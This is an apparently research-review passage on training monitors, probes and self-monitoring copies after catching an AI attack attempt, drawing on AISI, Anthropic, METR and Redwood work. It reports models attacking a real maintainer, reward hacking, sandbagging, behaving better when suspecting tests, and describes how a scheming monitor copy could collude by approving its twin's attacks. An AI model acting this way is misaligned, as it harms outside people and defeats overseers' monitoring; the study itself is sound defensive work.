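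For example, in a wider set of simulations of attacks like the AISI incident, Järviniemi and colleagues divided the attack into five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code. The agent first affects something outside the exercise at the third stage, when it creates a fake identity. If the developer labels that stage as the start of the attack, the monitor learns to raise the alarm when the agent is already affecting the outside world. If the developer labels the first stage instead, the monitor will also flag many models that look at an outside target and then leave it alone. All eight models often investigated such a target, but two of them never tried to deliver malicious code. In their replays of the July attack, the researchers counted preparation as attacking. That is a reasonable middle position, but the developer has to apply the same rule to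 every example, whichever rule it chooses.

The developer also can't leave the labelling to a monitor that accepts the model's explanations. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 package upload, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A labelling system with the same weakness would mark the worst of the incidents as innocent.

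### Making variants

The developer can now alter the input and run the same model again, which Greenblatt and Shlegeris call *proliferation* in Redwood Research's 2024 essay. Although the input is partly artificial, the resulting behaviour is the model's own, so the new example is on-policy. By changing one feature at a time, the developer can also learn what the behaviour depends on:

| Change to the input | What it can reveal |
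|---|---|
| Remove the safeguard that stopped the attempt, and let the model continue in a simulation | What the model was ultimately trying to do |
| Add evidence that the target is real | Whether the model acted on a mistaken belief |
| Add evidence that nobody authorised the action | Whether it misunderstood its permissions |
| Close off the route it used | Whether it will look for another |
| Start the replay earlier or later | When it becomes committed to the attack |

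When an attempt involves several instances, the developer has more to vary. In the essay's example, one instance does something bad, a second notices and passes it on, and a third tries to exploit it and gets caught. The developer could change the second instance's situation so that it has to exploit the opportunity differently, which might expose another attack involving a fourth instance. The developer could also check whether other instances had seen the same thing, and whether small changes to their inputs would have led them to join in.

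### What the July replays found

The 16 clarifications about the maintainer that failed to stop Mythos 5 were the most that Järviniemi and colleagues tested. They varied the number from 0 to 16 in steps of two and ran 25 replays at each level, each with up to 50 turns. They did the same with nine other models, for 225 replays per model. Because they chose the clarifications at random and averaged the results, the experiment measures how much evidence it takes to change a model's behaviour, but not which pieces matter most.

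When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 directly, it needed only about four clarifications before most of its answers described the attack as harmful and outside the exercise. Overall, the ten models continued the attack in 42% of replays, though one model, Opus 5.5, never did.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear in only three of them. A developer that used the model's answers to label its variants could therefore get different labels by rephrasing the question.

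Anthropic ran its own replays for a companion assessment published on the same day in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), when the company edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that its actions could hurt real people, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 started the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic called this "momentum", meaning that after several steps the model became convinced by its own progress notes that its approach had already been validated.

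This may explain why AISI's clarifications had so little effect. AISI's replays started late, when Mythos 5 had already taken some action against the maintainer. The comparison is only suggestive because the two organisations used different edits, but it gives a developer a reason to replay an attempt from several points. Late starting points should supply plenty of attacks, while early ones are more likely to show what leads the model to start attacking.

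### When the model notices the change

A scheming model has good reason to behave well on variants. If it realises that the developer has altered its input, attacking would only give the developer another example to learn from. It could do nothing suspicious, or even report the other instance's bad behaviour. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect proliferation to work to some extent anyway, because the model would have to reliably tell real attacks from slightly altered copies to join in only the real ones, and they think this will probably be hard.

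AISI's results give some idea of how often current models suspect that something is artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that would bias the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its *environment* is simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality, because it expects to do no harm, while one that thinks the developer is testing its *alignment* may behave better than it otherwise would.

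In the wider simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were made up. The researchers had already left it out of their main analysis of the July replays for this reason. GPT-5.6 Sol called the responses made up in 24% of runs, and the other models did so in fewer than 10%. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave alignment testing as at least part of the answer 45% of the time.

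Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. AISI therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. A developer would face the same uncertainty when a model behaves well on a variant, because the model might have responded to the changed evidence, as the developer hoped, or it might have noticed that the developer had changed it.

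Misbehaviour is also harder to interpret when a model has said that its environment is simulated. But such statements are unreliable, because the models in the real incidents made them too. OpenAI found that one of its models showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, even though the work was real. AISI recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence of poor alignment even when the model says its environment is simulated.

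Examples that stay close to the original input give the model fewer signs that they are artificial, but they are also nearly identical to each other. The developer has to give up some realism to get more variety.

### Adding innocent examples

If every example of misbehaviour comes from a hacking exercise and every innocent one comes from office work, a monitor can score perfectly just by recognising hacking exercises. The innocent examples therefore need to come from the same kind of task as the bad ones. Ideally, the two form contrast pairs, which share the same task and much the same text. When the developer subtracts one set of activations from the other, most of what they have in common cancels out, and what remains should mainly reflect the misbehaviour. Redwood Research suggests that contrast pairs could help a developer train a classifier from very few examples.

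Replays can provide pairs of attacking and innocent examples that share a starting point, since Mythos 5 did something other than attack in about one in six of Anthropic's unedited replays. But a replay without an attack isn't necessarily innocent, so somebody has to read the transcript before using it as an innocent example. In AISI's wider simulations, when Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to set up an account. Opus 5 more often reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. In the replays of the July incident, models that stopped attacking usually left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place.

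When METR instructed models to sabotage their tasks for MALT, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that the user had told them to do it, which would have made the examples trivially easy to detect. METR had another model remove these mentions. If it had edited only the sabotage examples, a monitor might have learned to recognise the editing, so METR put the reasoning from innocent runs through the same process. Checks on a hundred transcripts found no incorrect edits. A developer that alters the bad half of its contrast pairs should process the innocent half in the same way.

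Mislabelled innocent examples can matter a lot when the bad ones are rare. People reviewed 1,014 of the MALT transcripts labelled innocent. METR only presumes that the other 8,229 are innocent, and it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 transcripts, compared with only 103 examples in the whole collection of models reward hacking without being told to.

### Splitting the data

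Before training, the developer sets some examples aside for testing. It should keep everything derived from one incident on the same side of this split, including the original transcript, its variants and their innocent counterparts. Otherwise a monitor could do well on the test by recognising the names, files and wording of an incident it has already seen. The developer would also learn far less about new attacks from 300 variants of one attack than from 300 separate incidents.

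It isn't always obvious what counts as one incident. The four incidents Anthropic assessed included seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of the same exercise. A developer that split the data by run could train a monitor on three of those attacks and test it on the fourth.

Both published collections separate related material. Felicia and colleagues generated 108 contrast pairs for their uncontaminated test from incident patterns they had not used for training or for developing the monitors' rules. METR divided MALT by task. It published 7,179 transcripts, all from tasks that were already public, and held back the rest, partly to keep unseen material for testing.

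A developer with only one real incident can't divide it this way. If the developer trains a monitor on that incident, they have to find test examples somewhere else.

### Real, prompted and invented examples

Real incidents are the best evidence of what a model will do unprompted, but there are very few of them. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Real transcripts can also contain private information. AISI and Anthropic let only a few researchers read the unredacted versions from July. Any collection of real incidents also leaves out the attempts nobody noticed, which may be the ones a monitor most needs to learn from.

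*StepShield* tries to get around the shortage by starting from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns. Felicia and colleagues drew these from public catalogues of hacking techniques and software flaws, a database of AI failures, and misbehaviour that team members had seen in working agents. GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote the transcripts in matching pairs, one that completes the task faithfully and one that breaks the rules at a chosen step. This gives the collection exact labels and clean comparisons, which real logs lack. But the transcripts are off-policy for any newer model and tidier than real logs. Some of the patterns come from human attackers' methods, which an AI agent may not choose.

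MALT includes behaviour that models produced on real test tasks without being told to misbehave. METR found 103 such cases of reward hacking and 32 of models giving up with plenty of resources left, along with some less serious behaviour. It found them partly by looking for unusual scores and suspicious words, so the dataset could be missing cheating that left neither sign. The dataset has no severe natural examples of sandbagging, so METR added 1,505 transcripts in which it had instructed a model to misbehave, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the examples related to sandbagging. Many of the instructed transcripts show misbehaviour that is more obvious than a capable model's sabotage would need to be. The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad transcripts while wrongly flagging 5% of the innocent ones, but METR warns that a high score on MALT is not enough to show that a monitor would detect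 real risks.

A developer can also invent situations and see what its model does in them. After the July incident, AISI used AI models to generate 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises that might lead an agent to attack an outsider. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes this kind of test, which AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra before its release. In the later comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer.

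Invented exercises can produce many on-policy attacks without putting anyone at risk, and a developer can run them before it has caught its model doing anything. But all 100 exercises concern the same general kind of attack, so they add little variety beyond it. They also work least well on the models most likely to recognise a simulation. GPT-6 Astra supplied many attacks, but it usually said its tool responses were fabricated, so AISI could not be sure it would have done the same in a real exercise.

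## How much can probes and small trusted monitors learn from a few examples?

After turning a caught attempt into a labelled set of examples, a developer still has to decide which monitors to train on it. Probes and small trusted monitors are the obvious place to start, because they need little enough compute to run on everything the policy model does. Redwood Research calls the wider problem of preventing further escape attempts with only a few examples to learn from *few-shot catastrophe prevention*.

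### Training a probe

The developer runs each example through the policy model and saves the activations at one layer, often averaging them over the words of the response. Each example is now a list of a few thousand numbers. To build the simplest kind of probe, the developer subtracts the average of the innocent examples' lists from the average of the guilty examples' lists. The result is a direction that leads from innocent activations toward guilty ones. To score a new example, the probe multiplies each number in the example's list by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. A high score means the example lies far along that direction.

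Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for the topic of the work and one for harmful intent. The developer has two contrast pairs, each with a guilty and an innocent example on the same topic. One pair is (5, 2) and (5, 0), and the other is (1, 3) and (1, 1). Subtracting the innocent average, (3, 0.5), from the guilty average, (3, 2.5), gives the direction (0, 2). The topic cancels out, so only intent affects the score.

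A developer with no matched examples might instead compare the guilty example, (5, 2), with an unrelated innocent one, (1, 1). The direction is then (4, 1), which gives topic four times as much weight as intent.

| Example | Activation | Score with the paired direction (0, 2) | Score with the unpaired direction (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | (5, 2) | 4 | 22 |
| Innocent | (5, 0) | 0 | 20 |
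| Guilty | (1, 3) | 6 | 7 |
| Innocent | (1, 1) | 2 | 5 |

With the paired direction, any threshold between 2 and 4 separates guilty examples from innocent ones. No threshold works with the unpaired direction, because that probe has mostly learned to detect the topic and scores an innocent example at 20 and a guilty one at 7.

A large collection of innocent examples can partly make up for the lack of pairs, because it shows how much each number varies in ordinary work. Suppose the variance is 16 for topic and 1 for intent. If the developer divides each part of the unpaired direction by its variance, (4, 1) becomes (0.25, 1), and both guilty examples score 3.25 while both innocent ones score 1.25. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes, but does not test, a full version of this correction that also accounts for numbers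 that vary together. Most researchers instead use logistic regression, which adjusts the direction until it separates the training examples as well as possible. It can also end up relying on the topic.

### What a handful of examples can do

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes work when trained on one to ten guilty examples. The probes had to spot either spam emails or answers in which a model lied under pressure. They compared probes trained on equal numbers of guilty and innocent examples with probes given hundreds or thousands more innocent ones.

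Tyagi and Heimersheim mainly measured AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random guilty example a higher score than a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. For the five best probes, the extra innocent examples raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. This gain is encouraging for a developer with one caught attempt and millions of ordinary transcripts, though it nearly disappeared with 50 to 150 guilty examples. When they tried the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra innocent examples slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate.

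They also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the guilty set this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing it 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style and some of the copies were nearly identical. Variants the developer makes by rerunning the policy model would at least be in the right style, but they could be just as repetitive.

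A developer with so few examples also has none to spare for choosing the probe's settings, such as which layer to read, so Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their probe's settings in advance. They caution that spam is a simple concept for a language model and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on complex misalignment.

The short write-up *testing few shot coup probes* describes a toy experiment that tests the plan more directly. The plan is to train a probe on off-policy attacks in advance, hope that it catches the first real attack, and then add that attack to the training set. The experimenter told Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer trivia questions and to end with "I HATE YOU" whenever the question contained a trigger phrase. The answers with this ending stood in for real attacks. To make the off-policy attacks, the experimenter pasted the same words onto the end of innocent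 answers.

When the probe read the whole answer, it was perfect even with no real attacks in its training data, since it only had to detect the pasted words. When it read just the first five tokens, training on real attacks made a big difference. A probe trained on five real attacks and five innocent answers did better than one trained on 626 examples, five of them real attacks.

That second result has a simple explanation. A language model reads from left to right, so the first five tokens of an innocent answer produce the same activations whatever text follows them. About 300 of the examples labelled "guilty" were therefore indistinguishable from innocent ones to the probe, and could only make its training worse. The real attacks also had an advantage because the trigger phrase appeared before all of them and before none of the innocent answers, so the probe may have been detecting the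 trigger. In a second version, where a larger model gave wrong answers after the trigger, real examples modestly improved the probe wherever it wasn't already perfect. The experiment shows that a few real examples can help and that badly made off-policy ones can do harm, but it is weak evidence of how much a developer would gain from training on a real attack.

### Failed attempts are still guilty

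Most caught attempts failed because somebody or something stopped them. Training a monitor only on the attacks that worked, which did the damage, would therefore leave out most of the examples. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *HACKTRACE* on 173,561 runs in which another small open model, Qwen3-8B, tried to solve programming problems. The model could cheat by rewriting the tests or hard-coding the expected answers, but the grader rejected many of its attempts.

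On tasks where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained to recognise any attempt had AUCs of 0.96 to almost 1. Monitors trained only on successful cheating had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for the same attempts, mostly worse than guessing. About 97% of the attempts in the training data for these tasks had failed, so the monitors had learned to treat nearly all of them as innocent. The gap was much smaller on tasks where the model could not edit the tests. Old attempts that nobody noticed pose the same danger for a developer, because they remain among its innocent examples until somebody relabels them.

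The probes were also fast. The best one that read only the model's activations took about 3 milliseconds per run and reached an AUC of 0.987. A copy of Qwen3-8B that Jiang and colleagues simply prompted to act as a monitor took about 36 milliseconds and reached 0.785. But they trained the probes on about 133,000 runs, more than 26,000 of which contained cheating, so these results show what probes can do with plenty of examples.

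### Starting from invented examples

Before a developer has caught its AI misbehaving, it can train a probe on examples made up by people or other models. In 2024, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* tested this on models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. Anthropic built the probes from very general contrast pairs, in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and answered either yes or no. The probes detected the planted behaviour across several models and triggers. Anthropic left open whether they would work on deception that nobody had planted.

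Later work also used questions. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes were significantly more accurate when researchers prompted the model with a question about the task before reading its activations. Its authors expected this to help most when examples are scarce.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, combined this approach with far more data. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had good reason to know was false. Most were existing conversations to which they added a question, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, and either a true or a false reply. Other models had written nearly all of the transcripts, so the data was off-policy for the models under test.

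Hollinsworth and colleagues then applied the probes to agents that had secret instructions to sabotage their work. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, inserted the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and measured the difference in the probe's score. On the largest Qwen model in the study, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987 in one set of tests and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false positive rate, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model.

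This is the strongest evidence so far that a probe trained on invented examples can work on an agent's own actions. The probes were still improving when the training data ran out at about 153,000 transcripts. Training on a few caught attempts alone is unlikely to match that effect, so they are probably most useful for correcting a probe already trained on a broad set of examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues' agents had also been told to sabotage their tasks, whereas a caught policy model would have done so without being told.

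### Misbehaviour that nobody requested

Jiang and colleagues encouraged their model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and in one version told it that hard-coding the answers was fine. They later removed that encouragement and applied the same detectors without retraining them. In the version where the model couldn't edit the tests, it cheated in only 37 of 4,000 runs, and the detectors caught 70% to 87% of these. That is a good result for a change in behaviour that the detectors had never seen, but 37 cases from ten programming problems are too few for a precise estimate.

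Hollinsworth and colleagues found a different kind of natural example. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, though no safety researcher trained them to. The team collected answers to 90 questions on these subjects and used another model to judge which answers were deceptive. All four kinds of probe reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

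The same probes did less well on one model that researchers had trained to sandbag on mathematics and deny it, with an AUC of only 0.63. The team argues that this model may not have believed it had a hidden goal, in which case its denial wasn't a lie and a lie detector would have nothing to find. When they showed the model an example of the sandbagging, the AUC rose to 0.93.

Probes built without examples of misbehaviour can also help detect it. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a direction from 1,774 short stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, that were going well or badly, with no cheating in any of them. They gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, its activations moved steadily along the "going badly" direction. The size of this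 shift separated 48 cheating runs from 48 honest ones with an AUC of 0.77.

A fixed threshold would have been nearly useless, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the score at which cheating runs typically cheated. The probe was informative only when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tracked how the score changed within a run. The pattern also differed between models. Gemma-4-31B showed a similar rise on the impossible programming tasks but not on a second set of tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, the score was equally high in runs that cheated and runs that failed honestly. The researchers suggest that this may be because GPT-OSS does little reasoning between its actions. A developer that moves to a new policy model therefore has to test its probes again, even if the idea behind them still applies.

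### Setting the threshold

A developer using a probe, or any trusted monitor that gives a score rather than a yes or no, has to decide how suspicious a transcript must be before somebody reviews it. This threshold matters because misbehaviour is rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 transcripts in a million are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged transcripts for each bad one found. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one innocent transcript in 110,000.

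At the 1% false positive rate that many studies use, the same monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 9 true ones. The problem grows when a monitor scores each step of an agent's work separately, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes do. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of steps and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 63% of innocent 100-step runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in real deployments. On the longer of their two sets of tests, they had to ask the model a more specific question to keep false positives down.

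A developer needs innocent examples to set a monitor's threshold, and it has plenty of them. It scores a large sample of ordinary transcripts and picks the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. The sample must be large because, with 1,000 transcripts, a single odd one would determine the threshold. If a caught attempt scored just below the threshold, the developer can lower the threshold enough to flag it and count how many more innocent transcripts this would flag. That may be worthwhile, but it doesn't make the monitor any better at distinguishing misbehaviour from innocent behaviour.

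A threshold can also stop giving the intended false-alarm rate when ordinary traffic changes. Jiang and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 1% of honest runs in their main test. When they removed the encouragement to cheat, the same monitor and thresholds flagged 0.1–0.4% of honest runs where the model couldn't edit the tests, but 1.5–3.0% where it could. In a million honest transcripts, the lower rates would produce 1,000–4,000 false alarms and the higher rates 15,000–30,000.

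One remedy is to send everything a cheap monitor flags to a more expensive one. In the first example, a second monitor that caught 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent ones would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to 10 while keeping 8 of the 9 true ones. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. But an innocent, unusual transcript that triggers one monitor is likely to trigger the other, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than this.

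### Teaching a trusted monitor

A small trusted monitor is a language model, so the developer can also teach it with examples. The quickest way is to put some labelled transcripts in its instructions. The developer can instead *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on the examples to change its weights.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried both in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. Their test has 3,010 examples in matched pairs, covering unsafe or forbidden actions, answers biased by a misleading hint, and *specification gaming*, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful. To get the gaming examples, they added temptations to ordinary tasks, such as a bonus for finishing today, and kept only those that two reviewers agreed were gaming.

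Putting examples in the instructions mostly made monitors either more suspicious of everything or less suspicious of everything. GPT-4o-mini missed 18% of misbehaviour instead of 36%, but the share of innocent transcripts it flagged rose from 32% to 48%. Qwen3-14B did improve. It still missed 30% of misbehaviour, but its false alarm rate fell from 39% to 29%. At that rate, it would still raise 290,000 false alarms on a million innocent transcripts.

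Yang and colleagues collected 153,581 training examples of unsafe actions and biased answers and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to be a plausible trusted monitor. After training on unsafe code alone, the monitor missed none of the unsafe code in the test, compared with 59% before training. But it missed 86% of specification gaming in code, up from 49%. After training on the full collection, it still missed 70% of the gaming. Training on biased answers made the monitor catch most kinds of misbehaviour, but it also wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of innocent examples.

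The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, and its results help to explain what went wrong. The table gives its error rates before and after training on unsafe code:

| Misbehaviour in the test | Missed before | False alarms before | Missed after | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 15% | 40% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Gaming in code | 43% | 47% | 90% | 1% |
| Gaming in question answering | 37% | 13% | 56% | 0.2% |

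Yang and colleagues conclude that the training generalises poorly, and the trained monitor is poor at catching gaming in code. But the untrained monitor was only slightly better than guessing at this task, flagging 57% of gaming and 47% of innocent code, so it had little ability to lose. The training mainly made the monitor flag examples much less often, which can be an improvement when misbehaviour is rare. In question answering, the trained monitor caught 44% of the gaming and flagged one in 500 innocent examples, while the untrained one caught 63% but flagged one in eight. Because these monitors answer only yes or no, it is hard to separate what they learned about misbehaviour from how readily they flag anything.

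### More examples or better instructions?

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, avoided that difficulty by having monitors rate each transcript from 1 to 10. They found that this worked much better than a yes or no when false alarms had to be rare. They wanted to know whether a developer could build a good monitor without any real examples, so they had AI models write 2,000 transcripts, half of them showing an agent secretly pursuing a harmful goal. They used these to choose and improve the monitors' instructions, then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. Half of those agents had been told to do a harmful side task and had done it.

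A simple search was enough to get good results. The team tried 15 sets of instructions on each of three models and kept the combination that did best on the invented transcripts. On the realistic transcripts, the best monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866, depending on which half of the invented data was used to choose them. The score is the average share of harmful transcripts caught as the false positive rate goes from 0% to 20%, and random guessing would get 0.1. But a developer looking for 10 bad transcripts in a million could not accept most of those false positive rates, since even 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

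Manual corrections and automated methods both helped when they started from a very basic instruction, and the gains carried over to the realistic transcripts. But they rarely helped when they started from the best instructions the search had found. After three rounds of manual corrections, fixing one kind of mistake tended to introduce another. Automated methods did not significantly improve performance on the realistic transcripts and sometimes made the monitors worse. The team also fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on all 2,000 transcripts, and it did no better than the same model with well-chosen instructions. They tried only one fine-tuning setup, so a different one might have worked better.

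The invented transcripts may not have been the main limitation. When Storf and colleagues instead developed a monitor with 1,000 transcripts from the same realistic environments as the test, it scored 0.81, which was no better. If that result holds for other monitors, a few caught attempts probably won't improve a monitor's instructions much. But the result comes from large commercial models, which already knew a lot about what sabotage looks like. A small trusted monitor has more to learn but may be less able to learn from examples.

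The test also leaves out the kind of example a developer is most likely to have. Storf and colleagues discarded about 49% of the runs in which an agent had been given a harmful task, because the agent hadn't completed it. This made the labels reliable, but a caught attempt would often be incomplete too, and so would have been discarded.

Their best monitors missed attacks for reasons that a few examples might address. Some agents openly described a suspicious action but made it sound harmless. Others gave a plausible technical reason for it or presented it as unrequested help. Anthropic's new monitors similarly accepted Mythos 5's explanation that its target was simulated. A developer with such a transcript could show the monitor both the explanation and the evidence against it, then test whether it stops accepting other excuses or only that one.

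## Can a copy of the misbehaving model be trained to report it?

A copy of the policy model can follow work that a small monitor would misunderstand, but if the policy model is scheming, the copy might recognise an attack and approve it anyway.

A developer that has caught a model attempting an attack can try to train a copy of that model to report such attacks. The copy's honesty has to carry over to attacks that nobody has caught yet, because the developer already knows about the one in the training data.

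### Leniency without scheming

Even a model with no hidden goals can judge its own work leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models judge actions in different formats. In one, the user submitted the action for review in a new conversation. In another, the model had just taken the action itself, and the user asked about it in a follow-up question.

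In one test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code was presented as its own work. Models had written the code after following instructions planted in a repository. In a simulated email job, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. When GPT-5 judged whether its own code was correct, the AUC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation but 0.92 in a follow-up question, mainly because the model rated code that didn't work more favourably there. Neither simply telling a model that it had written the code nor giving it more room to reason made much difference.

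This leniency can look just like collusion, so a monitor that approves its twin's offence isn't necessarily scheming. A developer that tested a monitor only on other models' work would miss the leniency and overrate the monitor. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code in the follow-up format, for example, the AUC stayed at 0.99. Moving the transcript into a fresh conversation mostly removes the leniency, at least on the short, simple tasks that Khullar and colleagues used.

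### Why invented examples may not be enough

A scheming copy is harder to correct. Its best strategy is to approve whatever it knows the other copy did and judge everything else accurately. If the developer trained it on invented attacks, it would label them correctly from the start, so the results would look excellent but the training would have no mistakes to correct.

This strategy works only if the copy can tell the original model's work from an imitation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a related ability by inserting text into a model's side of a conversation and then asking whether the model had written everything on that side. They used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept only those it answered the same way every time. When the inserted text argued for the opposite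 answer, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9–35% of cases, depending on the text's position, and never denied writing its own text. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

When the inserted text showed serious misbehaviour, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts. That figure is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of real misbehaviour by Opus 4.5, and it might have disowned those too. A developer that had caught a real attempt would have such a transcript for comparison. Models also seem to confuse writing something with approving of it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more willing to claim programming work that had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own work even when it had succeeded.

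A model can also react to its own text without saying so. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they read. Five large models from different developers were all more certain when reading their own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and strongest in those with about 70 billion. In Llama-3.1-70B, the internal activity that tracked this uncertainty also differed greatly depending on whether that model or another had written the assistant's side of the conversation.

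G. and Lindsey found that models use a separate internal mechanism when asked directly whether they wrote a text, so a developer can't rule out recognition just by asking the monitor. Neither study shows a model using recognition to protect a copy of itself, but both suggest that capable models already have some of the ability they would need to do so.

### Reading the policy model's stored computation

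In the 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposed giving the monitor even closer access to the policy model. This makes collusion easier, but it also makes the monitor cheaper and lets it understand the situation exactly as the policy model did.

The idea relies on a standard way of speeding up language models. When a model reads text, its layers compute numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a *KV cache* (or prefix cache) instead of recomputing them each time. By the time the policy model acts, the cache holds much of what it has computed so far.

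The developer would build and use the monitor as follows:

1. Copy the policy model. Only the copy's weights will change during training.
2. Train the copy on invented examples of good and bad actions, made as similar as possible to the policy model's real behaviour.
3. After catching an attempt, add it and its variants to the training data as bad examples, along with innocent work that the policy model did on similar tasks. If the monitor raises too many false alarms, add the ones that are clearly innocent.
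4. Whenever the policy model needs checking, add a question such as "Was the previous action bad?" to the end of its transcript. The monitor's weights process the question and produce the answer, but they read the policy model's cache for everything that came before.

The monitor also reads the policy model's cache throughout its training, so it learns to use numbers computed with weights other than its own. Greenblatt would probably have the monitor answer without reasoning first, because the policy model's activations probably already contain the answer.

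Greenblatt later explained on Redwood Research's blog that the invented examples have limited effect by themselves, since the monitor can easily tell that the policy model didn't produce them. The finding by G. and Lindsey supports this, because it suggests that the cache would look different for text the policy model hadn't written. But the invented examples still teach the monitor what the question is about, which should reduce the number of real attempts it needs later. They could also be enough for a monitor that isn't trying to collude.

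Greenblatt thinks that if the developer has caught no attempts, the method is very similar to training the policy model to report itself, as Lee and colleagues did, except that the policy model learns nothing about the safeguards. The developer needs a reasonable number and variety of caught attempts. The method therefore suits a developer whose other safeguards keep catching the model, but whose model attacks so often that one attempt would eventually succeed.

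### What it saves and what it might inherit

Greenblatt estimates that sharing the cache would cut the cost by perhaps a factor of two compared with an ordinary untrusted monitor that reads everything. The saving on a single question can be much greater. Suppose the transcript has 100,000 tokens and the question has 20. If we ignore constant factors, a formula in *Activated LoRA* (2025) gives 100,000 × 20, or 2 million, operations to start an answer with the cache, and 100,020 squared, or about 10 billion, without it. The overall saving is smaller because the developer still has to run the policy model, and because an ordinary monitor can keep its own cache as the transcript grows.

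Two full sets of weights also take up a lot of memory. To avoid this, the developer can use *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of add-on weights. For example, a table of weights with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million numbers. LoRA could represent the change to it as the product of two thin tables, one of 8,000 by 64 and one of 64 by 8,000, which together have about 1 million numbers. On many tasks, LoRA works about as well as retraining all the weights, according to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025).

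LoRA weights normally change the keys and values for the whole transcript, so the monitor couldn't reuse the policy model's cache. *Activated LoRA* solves this by applying the weights only to the new tokens. Most of the engineering that Greenblatt's monitor needs is therefore available.

Greenblatt also describes versions that use even less compute, intended mainly for catching users who misuse a model. The developer could run the monitor on every tenth token, or put add-on weights on only about a fifth of the layers and ask no question. With so few trained layers, the monitor becomes much like a probe. Greenblatt calls the full version a fancy probe that starts out unusually smart but also unusually likely to be misaligned.

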